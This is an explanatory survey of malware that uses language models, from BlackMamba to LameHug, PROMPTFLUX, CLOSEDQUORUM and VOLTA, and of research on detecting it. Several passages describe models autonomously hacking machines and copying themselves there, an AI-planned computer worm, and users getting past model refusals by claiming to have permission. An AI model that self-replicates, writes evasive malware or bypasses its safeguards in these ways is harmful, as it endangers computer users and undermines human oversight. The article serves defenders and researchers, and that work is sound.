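The key and the connection to a provider are useful clues only when malware depends on someone else's service. PromptLock, a ransomware sample that turned out to be a proof of concept for an academic paper, used an open-weight OpenAI model through software for running models privately, so no provider could disable it by canceling a key. But SonicWall found that the program still contained written prompts, which a defender could search for in the file.

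Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge built demonstration malware that looks for a language model already installed on the victim's computer. It needs no outside API, and its code lacks the malicious parts until the local model writes them. The attacker has to use whatever model is installed, which may refuse or write poor code. The team suggested that organisations log and filter the requests sent to their local models, and treat a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests as a security feature.

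Malware could also carry its own model and run it on the victim's machine. Recorded Future reviewed cases up to late 2025 and found no confirmed example of this in public reporting. Most of the malware it examined called remote services. One example was LameHug, which Ukrainian authorities had found in use.

Researchers have since shown that the technical obstacles are smaller than they looked. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues had models break into deliberately vulnerable machines and install a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts to copy an open-weight model, and a much smaller open-weight model copied itself in 33% of attempts.

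A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a computer worm, malware that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one powerful graphics processor. When it took over a machine with such a processor, it installed the model there and used it to plan further attacks, including for copies running on weaker machines. The team ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4.

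The worm doesn't contradict Recorded Future's statement, because it ran only in an isolated virtual environment, as Mogensen (2026) reported in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. But it shows that malware can work without an outside model provider, so blocking OpenAI's address or cancelling a key would not stop such malware.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about detection. Every machine on the network had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran antivirus software, EDR or an active firewall. The researchers deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, including polymorphic code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore called the experiment stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation.

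The worm left plenty of traces. It connected back to its other copies over unusual network ports, added its own login keys to the machines it took over, and reused stolen passwords from one machine to the next. Guan and colleagues warned that a real attacker could direct the model to hide such signs. Running a model also takes time and hardware. Each target required hundreds of requests, and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network. That gives defenders longer to notice and isolate infected machines than a conventional worm would, though the researchers expect the delay to shrink as models get faster. They recommended dividing networks into sections so that one compromised machine cannot reach all the others, requiring fresh authorisation for each connection, and installing security patches faster.

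## The 2023 argument over AI-enabled cybercrime and what attackers have done since

BlackMamba appeared during a wider argument about whether language models would change cybercrime. Much of the alarm was about models helping people who could not program to carry out attacks. Check Point had used ChatGPT to produce the parts of a whole attack, and on 27 March 2023 Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that the chatbot could be invaluable to would-be criminals with little technical knowledge. That summer a seller on a hacking forum advertised WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual safety limits, which received heavy press coverage. CyberArk and HYAS were more worried that models would help malware evade detection.

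Marcus Hutchins had rejected both ideas in February. He is a former malware author who became famous in 2017 for stopping the WannaCry ransomware worm. In *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime*, a post on his blog MalwareTech, he described asking ChatGPT for a program to steal cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites, from the Chrome browser. The code looked for the cookies in the wrong place, expected the wrong file format and could not decrypt them. Hutchins noticed because he could read code and knew how Chrome worked, but a beginner would have been stuck. He also thought a beginner had no reason to try, since a Google search turned up thousands of finished examples and hacking forums sold custom malware.

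He called polymorphism "pretty much obsolete". He was writing about CyberArk's demonstration, but his objections apply almost unchanged to BlackMamba, which came out a month later. Like Holland after him, he argued that rewriting code does little to help an attacker against products that watch behaviour. Criminals who want to disguise a program can pay for a "crypting service", which he thought worked far better than ChatGPT. He also argued that the scheme fails once OpenAI notices and blocks the requests. "Obsolete" was a little strong, since even Holland still saw value in matching known patterns.

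Hutchins expected language models to improve, but he thought their filters would improve too and keep unskilled criminals out. He thought the models might be more useful to large operations that depend on conversation, such as troll farms and fake technical-support lines. Those who were alarmed expected more attackers and malware that was harder to catch. These predictions are hard to evaluate because nobody attached dates or numbers to them.

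### The first malware to query a model in real attacks

More than two years passed before anyone publicly reported malware of BlackMamba's general kind in a real attack. *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), an alert issued on 17 July by CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, described a program called LameHug. According to The Hacker News, CERT-UA had learned a week earlier of emails sent from hijacked accounts to government bodies. The emails impersonated ministry officials and carried LameHug in an attached archive.

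LameHug contains fixed requests in ordinary language. It sends them through the API of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returns Windows commands that collect information about the computer and its network and copy the user's documents. LameHug runs the commands without checking them, then sends the results to a server the attackers control.

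CERT-UA attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) pointed out that CERT-UA gave no reasons, but Google also attributed the campaign to APT28. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which tracks the malware as PROMPTSTEAL, said this was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

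LameHug closely resembles BlackMamba. Each program stores a written request, sends it to a well-known AI service and runs whatever comes back. The requests are quite different, though. Sims wanted a complete keylogger, so that its code would change on every run. LameHug's developers wanted short commands that any Windows administrator could look up, and they could have written those into the program with little loss. There are a limited number of ways to write a command that lists a computer's running programs, so the model probably adds little variety. Security software that monitors behaviour would still register one program surveying the machine and then copying documents in bulk.

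In *Analyzing LAMEHUG*, Vitaly Simonovich (2025) of the security company Cato Networks thought APT28 was experimenting. He pointed to the simple code, the lack of much effort to hide the use of AI, and the several versions that sent out stolen files in different ways. He also found that the malware had about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, which do the same job as API keys. Google thought the tokens were probably stolen. Cancelling one would not have disabled the malware, so an attacker can reduce the weakness of relying on a single key. Google also found newer samples with added disguise and a changed C2 method, so someone was evidently still developing LameHug.

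### Closer matches that stayed experimental

PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in early June 2025, is closer to what Sims had in mind. It is a dropper, a program that installs other malware, and it uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its source code so that signatures no longer match. One version was designed to rewrite itself completely every hour. Unlike BlackMamba, it saves each new version to disk, where a file scanner can examine it, and every version has to carry the API key and the instructions for the next rewrite.

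The malware was also unfinished. In some samples the author had switched off the self-rewriting step, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's computer or network. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. The file names suggested that the author wanted money, but Google did not link the malware to any known group.

HONESTCUE, which Google found in September 2025, works more like BlackMamba. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described it as a program that gets source code from Gemini, then compiles and runs it in memory, leaving no copy on disk. That code fetches and starts another piece of malware. Google thought one person or a small group was behind HONESTCUE and was probably still at the proof-of-concept stage.

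Unlike BlackMamba's request for a keylogger, HONESTCUE's prompt looks harmless. It is a request for code that downloads and runs a file, which many legitimate programs do, and Google thought nobody would consider the prompt malicious without knowing its context. This weakens one of the better arguments against Sims's design, that a fixed request reveals the malware. However, the attacker needs somewhere to host the final malware, which is an ordinary program that security software can examine in the usual way.

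Recorded Future has proposed a five-level scale for AI malware, from experiments at level 1 to campaigns that run without human oversight at level 5. In a review of cases up to late 2025, it put PROMPTFLUX at level 1 and LameHug at level 3. It found no verified case at level 5 and one disputed case at level 4. The disputed case was an espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code tool for most of the work. PROMPTFLUX is technically more ambitious than LameHug but ranks lower because a state hacking group used LameHug. The scale therefore partly measures adoption, and a high level does not mean that malware is hard to detect.

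### CLOSEDQUORUM and the small number of cases

An attacker could not redirect BlackMamba once it was running. In *The Closed Quorum* (September 2026), Ryan Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos, described CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that tries to overcome this limitation with language models. The Windows program, designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, queries up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) about what to do next. Each model picks an action, and the program carries out the one with the most votes.

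The models choose from a short menu that, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026), includes stealing data, hiding malicious code inside another program and keeping the malware on the machine. The sample had no code for an option named "move". DeepSeek's choice breaks ties, and if every model fails to answer, the program sleeps and tries again. There is no built-in way for a human to send it commands.

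Talos has not confirmed any victims. The publicly distributed copy contained placeholder API keys, so Fetterman never observed the whole system working, although other traces connected its developer to forum posts about payment-card fraud. Using four AI providers makes it more likely that one will respond, but it also makes the program easier to detect, because few legitimate programs contact several AI services while also accessing the part of Windows that stores passwords. Talos recommended looking for that combination.

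Fetterman had expected a boom in such malware after LameHug. When he reviewed the field about a year later, he found roughly nine named families, some of them research projects, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). He has since found about 20 more samples with CAIRN, a free toolkit whose development he led. According to Fetterman's *Introducing CAIRN* (2026), it looks for prompts and keys, as SentinelOne's researchers did, and needs only records about the files, not the files themselves. CAIRN counts programs that attack AI systems as well as LLM-enabled malware, so some of the 20 may have little in common with BlackMamba. Like SentinelOne's hunt, it can also miss well-hidden traces. Still, a few dozen samples in more than three years is very few for malware.

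Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, tried to measure how much AI-related malware reaches real organisations. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 samples, only 12 of which were found on customers' computers. The company's products raised alerts on all 12, and none needed a new method of detection. Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware probably written partly with AI, and none is described as querying a model while it ran.

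Unit 42's findings are good evidence that conventional tools catch conventional malware with some link to AI, but weaker evidence about malware like BlackMamba. The records from customers' computers end in June 2025, a month before CERT-UA disclosed LameHug, and the collection was so broad that it included cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name. Unit 42 could also count only malware that somebody had already identified.

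Two newer programs use models for another purpose. In *NIK C2*, Raghuprasad (2026) described a remote-control tool that Talos had found on an active server in October, and judged with moderate confidence that it was more than a proof of concept. The tool combines BlackMamba's two main ingredients, a keylogger and a built-in connection to OpenAI's API, but its developers did not use the model to write the keylogger. An operator uses the model to analyse stolen data, and sends the instructions through an ordinary C2 system with backup servers.

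The other program, VOLTA, steals passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, then sends a model a summary of the victim. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) reported that the model writes an assessment ranking what the victim owns by how much money a criminal could make from it. If one model refuses, VOLTA tries another, up to three in all. Like BlackMamba, it uses no server that the attacker owns. The stealing is again conventional, and the model saves the criminal the tedious work of sorting through what was stolen.

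### Malware that AI writes before the attack

Attackers more often use AI in advance, to write malware that never contacts a model. Some of the best evidence comes from attackers' carelessness with the logs that AI coding tools keep of what users type. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of such logs from people with plainly malicious aims and from others hunting for software flaws.

One user wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic and seemed to know little about programming. The user still got a working version, and appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to use it with. The model began to refuse requests only after it had supplied the basic tool. Other users were far more capable, and Talos found that skill largely determined what people achieved. Beginners got limited programs that they struggled to repair or improve, while experts built sophisticated ones.

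These logs count against part of what Hutchins wrote in 2023. By then, people who could barely program were getting working malicious tools from a model. Talos found that users could still often get past the filters simply by claiming to have permission. Hutchins was right that expertise would still matter a great deal.

On 3 June 2026, according to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), an attacker logged in to a network with stolen credentials and ran a script that listed its users, computers and groups. The script's title ended in "FULLY FIXED", it had a placeholder where a server's name should have been, and its output was excessively colourful, all of which suggested that AI had written it. The security company Huntress (2026) described the attacker's methods as familiar and the tool as a one-off. According to Security Affairs' *Attacker Used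 AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware*, Huntress's monitoring caught the activity because the sequence of actions looks the same whoever wrote the script.

Because the script existed nowhere else, the attacker got much of the benefit that HYAS claimed for BlackMamba, with no API key to lose, no prompt in the file and no connection to OpenAI for a defender to notice. The attacker could also test the script before using it. BlackMamba's method still has advantages, but most attackers so far seem to have decided that they aren't worth the extra points of failure.

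Some attackers have used AI specifically to disguise malware, also before the attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian hackers had used against Ukrainian organisations. The hackers had apparently used AI models to pad both with harmless code so that they would look innocent. For example, LONGSTREAM's code checks in 32 separate places whether the computer is set to daylight saving time.

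The same report weakens IBM's 2024 argument that code written by a model would be simpler than code written by a person. IBM based that argument on models far less capable than today's. Google found criminals with a working attack on a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, and had high confidence that a model had helped them find and exploit the flaw. The attack bypassed the tool's second login check but still required a valid password. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks it may have stopped them.

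### How Sims and Hutchins read the record

A slide in Sims's 2025 talk presents BlackMamba, EyeSpy and LameHug as examples of one pattern, in which a program sends a stored prompt to a model and executes the result. His timeline places widespread experiments with AI agents in 2026 and an "AI-driven cyber combatant" in 2027. The programs do share this design, and Sims deserves credit for building an example two years before APT28 did. But the shared design does not show that APT28 had learned anything from BlackMamba, or that either program was hard to detect.

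The talk also included a better experiment. Sims had AI agents devise a way to evade detection, then ran a well-known sequence of attack steps with and without it against Microsoft's endpoint security product. HYAS's account of BlackMamba included no such comparison and did not name the product tested. The slides from the talk do not include the results.

Hutchins had changed his mind very little by April 2026, when his employer, the security company Expel, interviewed him. In Expel's *AI malware* (2026), he repeated his case against AI-written polymorphic malware, arguing that criminals who can already buy good tools for rewriting code have no reason to build a worse version just because it uses AI. He said WormGPT was "like trying to paint your house with a toothbrush". He had also tried writing malware with newer models. They made him somewhat faster when he worked as an expert, but when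 he played a moderately skilled attacker, they tended to choose the most common techniques, which security products are best at detecting.

His economic argument fits most of the known cases and explains why LameHug, NIK C2 and VOLTA use models for things other than polymorphism. PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE are exceptions, since their developers evidently thought using models for polymorphism was worth trying, but nobody has reported a successful attack using either.

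Hutchins was less convincing about autonomy. He told Expel that language models could not truly reason, and that autonomous malware would need someone to build all the machinery around them. Within two months Guan and colleagues had built a laboratory worm that planned its own attacks, and by September Talos had found CLOSEDQUORUM. In November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reported that attackers had breached real organisations autonomously using an open-source framework for AI agents, which provided the machinery Hutchins had described. The framework is named Cairn but is unrelated to Talos's toolkit of the same name.
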